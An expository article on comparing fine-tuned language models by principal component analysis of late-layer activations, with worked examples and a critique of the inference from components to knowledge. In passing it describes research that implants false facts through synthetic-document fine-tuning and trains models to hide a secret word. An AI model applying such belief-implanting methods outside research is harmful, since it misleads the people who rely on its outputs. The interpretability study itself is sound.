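# Comparing what fine-tuned language models know by principal component analysis of their late-layer activations

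## Fine-tuning, activations and principal components

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Its developers first train it on a very large general corpus. They, or anyone else with a copy, can then train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Two copies fine-tuned on different data can end up able to state different facts. One way to look for such differences inside the models is to run both copies on the same inputs, record the vectors that a late layer computes in each, and find the main directions along which those vectors vary. The standard method for finding these directions is principal component analysis (PCA). Researchers who find different directions in the two copies often take this as evidence that the copies know different things.

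The comparison is one kind of *model diffing*, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines as the study of differences between models before and after fine-tuning. The field is young, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which builds on one method that examines changes in a model's weights and another that examines changes in its activations, notes that nobody had compared the two lines of work. PCA is much older, and Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, who described it decades before computers made it practical on anything but tiny datasets.

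### From a prompt to a prediction

Before a language model processes an input such as *The usual oven temperature for baking a cake is*, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This input becomes perhaps ten tokens. The example model here has eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and follows the design of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released publicly. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for a model of this size.

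For each token the model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers in an embedding table. The 32 layers then change these vectors one after another, and they do so only by addition. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every position in the text, a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. If hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as

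hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ is the output of the attention part and fₗ that of the feed-forward part. The running total is the *residual stream*. "Activation" has several uses in the literature; here it means the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, draw out a useful consequence of all this adding: the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything that every layer contributed, so a researcher can work out how far each contribution pushed the prediction.

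Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vector at the last position can draw on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look at the last position for any computation that depends on the full input. It is also a good reason to take the activation from there when using a single vector per prompt.

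After layer 32 the model rescales the last position's vector. In the Llama design this final normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, so a vector twice as long gives practically the same prediction. Next comes the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, some 525 million numbers in all. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or *logit*. A last function, the softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which makes them probabilities:

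p(next token) = softmax(U · norm(h₃₂))

with U for the unembedding matrix. For the cake prompt an ordinary model should give a high probability to a token such as *350*, the usual figure in degrees Fahrenheit. To write more than one token, the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

### Forms of fine-tuning

Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, adjusts all the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pre-trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on far less text. In its simplest form, it can change every weight.

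Since that takes a lot of memory, many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which freezes the old weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the base model multiplies an input x by a matrix W, the adapted model computes

Wx + BAx

in which B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W, but the two matrices hold few numbers between them. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it has 16.8 million weights, and an adapter of rank 16 (B has 16 columns, A has 16 rows) has 131,072, which is under one per cent. Prasanth K K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, treats the term BAx as the adapter's own contribution to the activations. Detaching the adapter gives back the base model exactly, and one base model can serve with several adapters in turn. Amouhadi (2026), in *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, for example, trained two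 for Llama-3.1-8B. The training set for one was 950 tautologies and dictionary definitions; for the other it was 110 examples asserting that an invented object is both a square and a circle.

Chat training is fine-tuning on a larger scale and with a broader purpose. A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet answer questions as an assistant would. Meta's Llama team describes teaching it to do so through several rounds of two procedures. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example instructions with good responses. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of responses and shifts probability towards the one people preferred. Chat training changes how a model behaves on nearly every topic, so a difference between a chat model and its base can come from style, format or willingness to answer as easily as from factual knowledge.

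Narrow fine-tuning is the other extreme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty learned false facts, six learned to give harmful advice (on medicine, extreme sports or investments), six learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, and one learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. These models are useful for testing a comparison method because the researcher knows what fine-tuning taught them.

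The false facts matter most for questions about knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implant them by *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), proposes specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a LoRA adapter on the mixture. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the fine-tuned model brought up the implanted fact too often in answer to unrelated questions. The 24 facts in their main experiments range from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew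 its application to join the BRICS group) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

Researchers compare two fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly because the copies start out identical. They have the same layers and the same width, and before fine-tuning, the 17th number in an activation of one copy is the same quantity as the 17th number in the other. Two models trained separately from scratch have no such correspondence. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights only slightly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared activations before and after training in four variants of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, each fine-tuned on a different task, and remarks that a naive analysis would suggest the training had barely changed the model's internal geometry. The researcher therefore has two large tables of activations that mostly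 agree, and needs a way to condense them.

### Principal component analysis

Let a researcher run n inputs through a model and keep one activation of dimension d from each. Stack these as the rows x₁, …, xₙ of a matrix with n rows and d columns. Compute the mean row μ, subtract it from every row, and call the result Y. The covariance matrix is then

S = YᵀY / (n − 1)

which is a d by d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how far each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. The last step is to find the eigenvectors of S, the directions that S stretches or shrinks without turning:

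S vₖ = λₖ vₖ

Each vₖ has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The vectors are sorted by eigenvalue, largest first, so v₁ is the first principal component (PC1), v₂ is the second (PC2), and so on. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along vₖ. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes the same result as a search that first finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those already found, until none are left. Shlens also lists the method's assumptions, including that large variance marks the interesting structure.

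The *score* of input i on component k is its position along that direction, (xᵢ − μ) · vₖ. The *explained variance* of component k is its share of the total variance, λₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Here "principal component" means the eigenvector, as in *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026), whereas Jolliffe and Cadima use the term for the column of scores. The sign of a component is arbitrary because vₖ and −vₖ both satisfy the equation, so two programs can draw mirror-image plots of the same data.

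PCA on n inputs gives at most n − 1 components with any variance, however large d is. After centring, the rows of Y add up to zero, so the last row follows from the others and the n rows span at most n − 1 dimensions. Similarly, two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, whatever the dimension of the space around them. Amouhadi's analysis uses seven prompts under three conditions (the base model and the two adapters), which gives 21 activations of dimension 4,096, so at most 20 of the 4,096 possible components have any variance.

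As an example small enough to work by hand, suppose a model with a width of 2 computes the activations (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4) for four prompts. Their mean is (5, 3).

| Prompt | Activation | Minus the mean | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 5) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

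In the centred column, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, and so do the squares of the second. The products of the two coordinates add up to 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a covariance matrix with 10/3 on the diagonal and 6/3 off it. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives 16/3 times (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 4/3 times (1, −1), so these two vectors are the eigenvectors. Scaled to length 1, PC1 is (0.71, 0.71) with variance 16/3, and PC2 is (0.71, −0.71) with variance 4/3. The total variance is 20/3, so PC1 explains 80 per cent of it and PC2 explains 20 per cent.

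If we replace the first two prompts with a milder pair, whose activations are (5.5, 3.5) and (4.5, 2.5), the mean is still (5, 3), but the variance along (1, 1) drops from 16/3 to 1/3, and (1, −1) becomes PC1 with 80 per cent of the total variance. The components change even though the model does not, because they describe a set of activations, which depends on the choice of prompts as well as the weights.

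Principal component analysis does not determine what a component means. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 explains 78.8 per cent of the variance and weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so they read it as overall size. PC2, with 16.7 per cent, contrasts the lengths with the heights and widths, so they read it as shape. These readings are possible because each coordinate is a named measurement. An activation's 4,096 coordinates have no such names, so a component has to be interpreted some other way, for instance by seeing which prompts score high on it.

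Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, ran PCA on the output vectors of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, before and after fine-tuning it separately on three text-classification datasets. After fine-tuning, the first few components explained a larger share of the variance. The number of components that gained was close to the number of classes in the task: one for film reviews with two classes, four for news stories with four, and 13 for encyclopedia entries with 14. Matton and de Oliveira suggest that the vectors take on about as many dimensions as there are categories, but say they have not substantively tested this. Even if they are right, the idea concerns how a model sorts texts, and BERT can learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones without learning any new facts about films.

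### The question behind the comparison

The person running the comparison usually cares about facts. For now, we can say loosely that a model knows something if it can produce it or use it. A model implanted with the cake fact should answer 450 °F when asked, and should also set that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, one of the tasks Slocum and colleagues gave their models. They also ran stricter tests, such as whether a model maintains the claim in a hostile debate. The researcher has two fine-tuned copies, perhaps without access to the training data, and wants to find out what one can produce or use that the other cannot. *Diff Mining* (2026) has the similar aim of characterising what a fine-tuned model has learned, and does so by comparing its logits with those of its base model. Final-layer activations are only a normalisation and a matrix multiplication away from those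 logits, so it is reasonable to compare activations too. But PCA returns directions and variances, while the researcher wants a finding such as "this model says to bake cakes at 450 °F".

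## How the comparison is made and what is inferred from it

Some researchers already infer what a model knows from the principal directions and variances of its activations. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned a model on mathematics and measured how far its activations moved along their first two principal components. They argue that this method gives "a more faithful account of its internal knowledge state" than comparing weights does, and that it can distinguish erased knowledge from a harmless rearrangement of the weights. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses the same measurement to compare training procedures. We need the details of the method to judge the inference, because small choices in it determine which differences between two models can appear.

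### From test inputs to labelled components

The researcher first chooses test inputs and runs every model under comparison on them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full example in *The Assistant Axis*. They wanted to find the main directions along which a chat model's activations vary when it plays different characters. With a language model's help, they listed 275 roles, from *gamer* to *hive*. They wrote five instructions for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 responses per role. Another language model then judged whether each response showed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. Otherwise, the activations recorded for *pirate* could include some from responses in which the model refused to play a pirate.

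The next choice is the token position. For a single prompt, the last token is the natural choice, but Lu and colleagues average over all the tokens of a response. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the first token of each step in a chain of reasoning, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses the last prompt token in some analyses and the average over prompt tokens in others. Averaging can hide a fact that few tokens carry. If only one token in ten carries it, the average has a tenth of the signal and a hundredth of its variance.

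Comparing activations is also harder if the inputs include responses, because two models write different ones. Tokens at the same position in the two responses then don't correspond, and a difference in activations may reflect only a difference in the text. Lu and colleagues avoided this when they compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B by running the base version on the chat version's responses.

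The choice of layer can greatly change the result, even near the end of the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports PCA on 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers. PC1 explained over 90 per cent of the variance in five of the middle layers, 45 per cent in the second-to-last layer and 64 per cent in the last, but only 6 per cent after the final normalisation. A researcher who reports results for "the final layer" therefore has to specify whether the activations were taken before or after normalisation.

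The researcher then centres the data by subtracting a mean. With two models, this can be the mean of all the activations or each model's own mean. Subtracting each model's own mean removes any constant difference between the two. Some researchers also rescale the data. Chang and colleagues, who put vectors from all layers into a single PCA, centre each layer separately and divide it by its typical size, so that layers with large activations do not dominate. Centring and rescaling each model separately in the same way would remove both a constant difference between the models and a difference in overall scale.

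After running PCA, the researcher labels the components, usually by sorting the inputs by score and looking at the two ends of the list. Lu and colleagues did roughly this with their roles, ranking them by the cosine similarity between each role's centred vector and the component. In Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, PC1 had *evaluator*, *examiner* and *reviewer* at one end and *bohemian*, *wanderer* and *trickster* at the other. They interpreted the component as running from role-playing to Assistant-like. They labelled PC3 of the same model "empathetic ↔ blunt", with a question mark. The labels are human judgements about a list, and they become less reliable for lower-ranked components.

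The researcher can also project a component through the unembedding matrix U. After vₖ is multiplied by the constants in the final normalisation, multiplying U by the result gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. That number is roughly how much the token's logit would rise if the activation moved one unit along vₖ, ignoring the change in the vector's length. If *450* were near the top and *350* near the bottom, the researcher could label the component with the fact itself, whereas a sorted list of prompts might show only that the component concerns baking. This works best at the final layer, because moving along vₖ at an earlier layer also changes what the remaining layers add, and the projection leaves that out.

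### Applying PCA to two models

The simplest variant runs PCA on each model separately and compares the results. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, do this to study *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular data. Their "PCA similarity" is the cosine of the angle between the original model's PC1 and the updated model's PC1. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They read −1 as a reversal of direction, but the sign of a component is arbitrary, so −1 describes the same line as 1.

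Pooled PCA stacks the activations of all the models into one matrix, so every model gets scores on the same axes. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to plot the base model and several fine-tuned models on the first two components, with an arrow from the base model's average position to that of each fine-tuned model. The reported drift is the distance between the models' average activations in the full activation space, so it includes differences that the plot leaves out.

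A third possibility is to find the components of the original model and project the updated model onto them. Xu and colleagues call their version "PCA shift". Along component k it is the updated model's average projection minus the original's, which simplifies to

shiftₖ = (x̄ₙₑw − x̄ₒₗd) · vₖ

where the x̄ are the two models' average activations. The measure depends only on the averages. If fine-tuning moves half the prompts up and the other half down by the same amount, the shift is zero.

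Xu and colleagues use the first two components to compute a distance at each layer, then average the distances over layers. Huan and colleagues average the coordinates over layers first, so a shift of +10 in one layer cancels a shift of −10 in another. The sign of each layer's PC1 is arbitrary, so their result depends partly on the signs the software assigns.

The researcher can also subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, for the same token of the same input, and run PCA on the differences. Chopra examined such components for models whose activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the base model's throughout training. If two vectors have equal length and a similarity of 0.98, their difference is about a fifth as long as either one, so PCA on the activations themselves would mostly describe what the two models share.

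The differences can be centred or not, and the choice matters. Most PCA programs subtract the mean automatically, so they centre the differences by default. EasySteer, a software package by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), includes a method for pairs of prompts, one with some concept and one without, that applies equally well to pairs of models. For each pair, it subtracts the midpoint from both activations, which leaves half the difference and minus half the difference. These always average to zero, so even a program that centres automatically finds the same directions as PCA on the uncentred differences would. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, so the package chooses the one that gives the first members of the pairs the higher average score.

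### The parts of an activation

We can see what each variant measures by splitting every activation into four parts. Let x(m, i) be the activation of model m on prompt i. Then

x(m, i) = μ + o(m) + p(i) + r(m, i)

The grand mean μ is the average over all models and prompts. The model offset o(m) is the average for model m minus μ, and the prompt effect p(i) is the average for prompt i minus μ. The interaction r(m, i) is what remains after subtracting these three terms, and it depends on the model and the prompt together. For each model, the interactions sum to zero over the prompts.

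Now subtract model A's activation from model B's on the same prompt. The grand mean and the prompt effect are the same in both, so they cancel:

x(B, i) − x(A, i) = [o(B) − o(A)] + [r(B, i) − r(A, i)]

The first bracket is the average difference, which is the same for every prompt. Centring the differences removes it and leaves only the interaction. A specific new fact should show up in the interaction, since a model that has learned a false baking temperature should differ from its base on prompts about cakes and hardly at all on prompts about tax law. Changes of style or format are more likely to affect every prompt and so to end up in the average difference. This is only a rule of thumb, because the split depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

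Scientists who run designed experiments have long used the same split. The tutorial *ANOVA simultaneous component analysis* describes a method that divides a table of measurements into a part for each experimental factor and a part for their interaction, then runs PCA on each part. According to the tutorial, this can reveal subtle effects that other sources of variation normally mask. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) similarly divides recordings from brain cells to separate activity that varies with the stimulus from activity that varies with the animal's decision.

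The formula in *Improving the analysis of designed studies by combining statistical modelling* has an extra term for error, which experimenters can estimate by repeating a measurement. Repeating a prompt gives practically the same activation, so there is no such estimate here, and the interaction includes every quirk in how a model responds to a particular wording. *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets* warns that the factors' shares of variance may be biased if the design is unbalanced, which is a good reason to give every model exactly the same inputs.

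Crop scientists also have to choose whether to centre their data. *Yield stability and GxE interaction of green-seeded fenugreek across diverse environments* uses two standard analyses of how plant varieties perform in different places. Before looking for components, one removes the average of every variety and every place, while the other removes only the place averages, so its components still show which varieties do well everywhere. If we replace varieties with models and places with prompts, the first analysis matches centred differences and the second matches uncentred ones. Both also work for more than two models.

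### A worked example

Suppose model A is the base model and model B has learned that cakes bake at 450 °F. Each gets four prompts: a cake recipe that needs the baking temperature, a smart-oven program that needs the same temperature, a recipe for boiled eggs, and a program that sorts a list. The activations have three axes. Axis 1 is the topic, with cooking at +3 and programming at −3 in both models. Axis 2 is a style change that affects B on every prompt. Axis 3 represents the new fact in B.

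| Prompt | Model A | Model B | B minus A | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, cake | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Program, cake | (−3, 0, 0) | (−3, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Recipe, eggs | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 4, −1) | (0, 4, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Program, sorting | (−3, 0, 0) | (−3, 4, −1) | (0, 4, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

B has −1 on axis 3 for prompts unrelated to cakes because the example leaves out an average to keep the arithmetic simple. More naturally, the fact would add 2 on cake prompts and 0 elsewhere. The average of those values is 1, which belongs to the offset, and the deviations from that average are +1 and −1.

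The grand mean is (0, 2, 0), and the offsets are (0, −2, 0) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B. B's activation on the cake recipe therefore splits as

(3, 4, 1) = (0, 2, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (3, 0, 0.5) + (0, 0, 0.5)

in the order grand mean, offset, prompt effect and interaction. Half of the new fact lands in the prompt effect, which averages over both models.

In pooled PCA there are eight activations. On axis 1 they all lie 3 from the mean, so the variance is 9 (dividing by the number of points, which is simpler here than dividing by one less). On axis 2 they all lie 2 from the mean, so the variance is 4. On axis 3, four of them are 0 and four are 1 or −1, so the variance is 0.5. No two axes vary together, so the axes are themselves the components. The same calculation for the other variants gives:

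| Variant | Parts that can vary | Components, with variance and share |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | Prompt effect, interaction | Topic 9 (100%) |
| Model B alone | Prompt effect, interaction | Topic 9 (90%), fact 1 (10%) |
| Pooled | Offset, prompt effect, interaction | Topic 9 (67%), offset 4 (30%), fact 0.5 (4%) |
| Differences, uncentred | Offset, interaction | Offset 16 (94%), fact 1 (6%) |
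| Differences, centred | Interaction | Fact 1 (100%) |

With the same models and prompts, PC1 is the topic in pooled PCA, the offset between the models in uncentred differences, and the new fact in centred differences. A researcher who looked only at PC1 would conclude from pooled PCA that A and B agree, and would find a change unrelated to cakes in the uncentred differences. Projecting B onto A's components does worst. A's activations vary only with the topic, and the topic average is the same for both models, so the measured shift is zero. This method cannot detect a change in a direction in which A's activations do not already vary.

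If the change of style is twice as large, so that B has 8 on axis 2, the pooled variances become 16 for the offset (63 per cent), 9 for the topic (35 per cent) and 0.5 for the fact (2 per cent). PC1 is now the offset, and a plot of the scores would show two well-separated clusters, one for each model. This would look like strong evidence that the models know different things, although B has learned nothing more about cakes or anything else. The centred differences do not change.

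In the last case, the offset is 4 again, but another cake recipe and another cake program replace the eggs and the sorting. B now has +1 on axis 3 for every prompt, so every difference is (0, 4, 1). Centring the differences leaves nothing, so the fact is lost. In pooled PCA, the fact appears only as part of a single direction, (0, 4, 1), which also includes the style, and no calculation on these four prompts can separate the two. Four prompts unrelated to cakes would also hide the fact.

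Real activations show similar effects. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the activations of modified and unmodified prompts for six kinds of property. It finds that PC1 of the average differences is a common signal that the prompt has been modified. PC1's share of the variance was lowest in Llama 4, at 68 per cent. Probes trained to detect the six properties gave nearly perpendicular directions, so the activations contained more than that one signal.

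Amouhadi ran pooled PCA on the base model and the two adapters described earlier. A classifier given the first three components identified which of the three conditions an activation came from with 100 per cent accuracy on prompts it had not seen. That shows a consistent difference between the conditions, but a constant offset would be enough to produce it. On one of the seven prompts, the activations of the base model and of the adapter trained on contradictions were more alike than on the other six. This interaction between condition and prompt is better evidence of a specific change, though it rests on a single prompt.

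### Five premises between components and knowledge

Suppose a researcher does the analysis well, finds axis 3, sees the cake prompts at one end of it and concludes that B knows something about baking cakes that A does not. To generalise from this to a method for finding differences in knowledge, the researcher has to assume five things:

1. The test inputs bring out the knowledge. At least some of them must make the model use it at the token where the researcher records the activation, and others must not.
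2. Late layers carry the knowledge. It has to be present in the vectors there, in a form that differs between a model that has it and one that lacks it.
3. The knowledge has enough variance to show. It must be among the few components that anyone inspects. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), for example, activations for two sets of fine-tuning data overlapped completely on the first two components, though a linear probe could separate them.
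4. Components of the two models can be matched. If PC3 in one model looks different from PC3 in the other, it must be possible to tell a changed direction from a change in the ranking.
5. A matched difference is a difference in knowledge, and not in style, confidence, topic or willingness to answer.

If these assumptions fail for the inputs, the layer or the variance, the researcher misses a real difference in knowledge. If they fail for the matching or the interpretation, the researcher reports a difference that does not exist. Someone who finds no difference therefore has to defend the first three assumptions most of all, while someone who reports one has to defend the last two.

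### Whether the test inputs bring out the knowledge

The inputs clearly affect the result. Huan and colleagues started from one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it on the same mathematics problems in three ways. Two versions imitated solutions from a larger model, with or without its long reasoning. The last learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. This is how far each moved from the base model, by their measure, on three groups of tasks:

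| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without reasoning | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

On mathematics, the two imitating models shifted by similar amounts, both more than twice as far as the model trained by reinforcement. On general tasks, such as conversation and following instructions, the two models with reasoning shifted by similar amounts, and the third moved three times as far. The order is the same in every column, which supports Huan and colleagues' main conclusion that reinforcement learning disturbs the model least, but how far apart two of these models are depends on the tasks. The size of the shift also does not track performance closely. On general tasks, the models with shifts of 38.2 and 36.9 had average accuracies of 21.1 and 53.2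 per cent.

A more direct test compares inputs that concern the changed knowledge with inputs that do not. Xu and colleagues ran such a test on Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. They trained it to lose certain material while keeping the rest, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. In the stronger of two runs, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent on the material to be forgotten and from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent on the material to be kept. The average distance in the plane of the original model's first two components was 26.0 on the first kind of input and 8.4 on the second. In the milder run, the distances were 11.8 and 6.3. A researcher who had only the second kind of input would have seen a third to a half as much drift, and could not have told from the distance what was lost.

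The contrast disappears when training damages the whole model. With a cruder method, a high learning rate and a hundred successive requests to forget, accuracy fell to about zero on both kinds of material, and the distances were 133 and 121. Broad changes show up on almost any input, but detecting a narrow one, such as a single implanted fact, requires the right prompts.

How much a narrow change adds to the variance is easy to calculate. Suppose the fact moves the activation by a distance s on a fraction q of the prompts and leaves the others alone. Its variance in the centred differences is then

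s² q (1 − q)

In the worked example, s is 2 and q is a half, so the variance is 1. If only one prompt in a thousand concerns cakes, the variance is 0.004, or 250 times smaller, and the component would probably be hard to find among thousands of small changes that fine-tuning made elsewhere. If every prompt concerns cakes, the variance is zero. The variance is largest when half the prompts concern cakes, so the researcher has to know roughly what the fact is before choosing the prompts.

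Even then, the two halves should differ in as little else as possible. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) took considerable care over this. They wrote 653 descriptions of emotional difficulty in six versions each, such as a plain statement or a clinical note, and tried to predict from a model's activations how freely it would speculate about the user's state. Probes tested on a version they had not been trained on scored between 0.73 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs in the prompts scored between 0.89 and 0.94, though it may have had an easier test, with every version represented in its training data. Much of the difference between two groups of activations may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

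Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes the effects of wording that both models share, but not those that fine-tuning added. A model trained on thousands of documents about baking may respond differently to the word *cake*, or to anything laid out like a recipe, regardless of what it has learned about oven temperatures. The comparison prompts should therefore include questions about cakes that are unrelated to ovens, and questions about oven temperatures for other food.

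If the researcher already suspects that the models differ on a fact, they can check that the inputs work by asking both models the question and comparing the answers, much as Lu and colleagues tested whether a response showed its role. If fine-tuning left the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix unchanged, two models that give different probabilities to *350* and *450* must have different final-layer activations at that position, so the premise holds. But the researcher has then already learned about the difference from the answers and hardly needs the components to find it.

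The method would be more useful where nobody knows what to ask, but the evidence that it works there is mixed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* finds signs of the training data even on unrelated text, so a comparison can reveal something about the new material without inputs that concern it. But a signal that appears across all sorts of unrelated text belongs mostly to the offset, which centring removes. Such a signal can also suggest that a model was trained on documents about baking without showing which temperature it learned. To show the temperature, the test inputs have to include a prompt where it matters. If a broad set of inputs produces no component about cakes, that is only weak evidence that the two models agree about them.

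## What late-layer activations contain

A prompt that makes a model use a fact helps little if the researcher records the activation at a layer where the fact does not appear. Many comparisons use the last layer because its output is only one step from the prediction. For the same reason, the vector there only has to contain enough information to produce that prediction.

### The final layer and the next token

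In the 32-layer example model, layers 11 to 32 build on the vector that leaves layer 10 at the same position, and that vector also affects later tokens through attention. The vector that leaves layer 32 is used only to score the next token, so training rewards only its effect on the scores.

The vector can contain more than the highest-scoring token. Information from earlier layers stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. The scores of 128,256 tokens can also hold much more information than which one is highest. For example, a model about to write *preheat* might still give *450* a slightly higher score than its base model does. But such traces are probably small compared with the differences between prompts that call for different words.

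Suppose we compare a base model with one that has the implanted cake fact. After *The usual oven temperature for baking a cake is*, the base model favours *350* and the other favours *450*, so their final activations must differ. After *Before mixing the batter for a cake, bakers should*, both probably continue with *preheat*, so their final activations may be nearly the same, even though the models will disagree a few words later. If the prompt asks whether it is true or false that cakes bake at 450 °F, the activations differ, but mainly along the direction that separates *True* from *False*. Any other disputed statement would give much the same direction, so the component would show that the models disagree but not what they disagree about.

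In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model. They ran PCA on activations from layers 20, 25, 30 and the last, using inputs in English, German, French and Hindi. The last-layer plots looked similar across languages, which they attribute to the possible answers being the same. They did not test this explanation, for instance by giving each language different answers, but we should expect this result if the final vector is only used to score the next token. Similar last-layer plots are poor evidence of similar ability, since before any further training the model classified 89 per cent of English product reviews correctly and 82 per cent of Hindi ones.

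In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. These are random processes with a hidden state that produces a symbol at each step and then may change. To predict the next symbol well, a model has to track its *belief*, meaning how probable each hidden state is given the symbols so far. Dai and colleagues passed every layer's activations through the unembedding matrix and measured how much probability fell on the symbols in use. They conclude that the later layers' activations are already in the output space. The late layers also formed a separate group from the early and middle ones on a measure of similarity between layers.

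The same experiments give a reason to prefer late layers for PCA. Dai and colleagues tried to recover the belief from only the first few principal components of each layer. This worked worst in the middle layers, where the belief was spread across many directions, and better in the early and late ones. About 64 to 128 components captured most of it. Someone who inspects only five components is therefore more likely to find this kind of information in a late layer than in a middle one. But we would expect the belief to be prominent near the output because it bears directly on the next symbol, and that reason does not apply to facts that the next token does not depend on.

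### Where models recall facts

A different kind of experiment suggests that models recall facts well before the final layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) uses *causal tracing*. For the prompt *The Colosseum is in the city of*, the researcher first runs the model normally and records its activations, then runs it again with noise in the embeddings of the subject, *The Colosseum*, which usually stops the model from answering *Rome*. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, restoring one recorded activation at a time, and measures how far the probability of *Rome* recovers. If restoring an activation brings the answer back, that activation carries information that the noise had destroyed.

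Based on these results, Meng and colleagues propose that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last token of the prompt. In the example, the middle layers would retrieve the city at the last token of *Colosseum*, and attention would copy it to *of*, where the model has to predict *Rome*.

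Geva and colleagues (2023) report in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that the subject's vector first gathers many attributes of the subject, and attention later extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. Where attention extracted the right attribute, that attribute's average rank among all tokens in the vocabulary was about 1,000 in the subject's own vector, compared with 1 in the output of attention. When they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from early layers, which had not yet gathered the attributes, the rate of extraction fell by up to half.

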